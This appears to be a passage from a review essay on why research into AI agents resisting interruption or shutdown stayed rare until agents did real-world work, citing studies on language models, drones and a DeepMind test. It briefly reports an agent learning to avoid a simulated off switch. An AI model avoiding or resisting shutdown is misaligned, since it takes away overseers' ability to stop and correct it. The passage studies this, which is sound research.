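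A lack of practical need seems more important. Gu and colleagues write that most applications of reinforcement learning are still "merely simulations" that take no account of safety. Researchers stop a simulated agent by ending the program, and the agent normally has no action that could prevent this, so resistance to shutdown did not come up for someone training a simulated robot to walk. In its test, DeepMind had to put the off switch inside the simulated world before an agent could learn to avoid it.

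Interest grew once agents began to do real work that people might want to interrupt, as it should have if need is what matters. The growth was mainly in research on language models, such as the recent studies that Biyani and colleagues cite. The survey by Kushwaha and colleagues, from the same period, shows no sign of this interest, perhaps because it covers cars, drones, power grids and medical treatment, where the usual worry is that a machine will cause an accident before anybody can stop it.

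The drone paper fits this explanation well. Pilots and collision-avoidance systems already override a drone's navigation program, so Conrad and colleagues had to deal with interruptions whether or not they believed that a drone might one day resist its operators.
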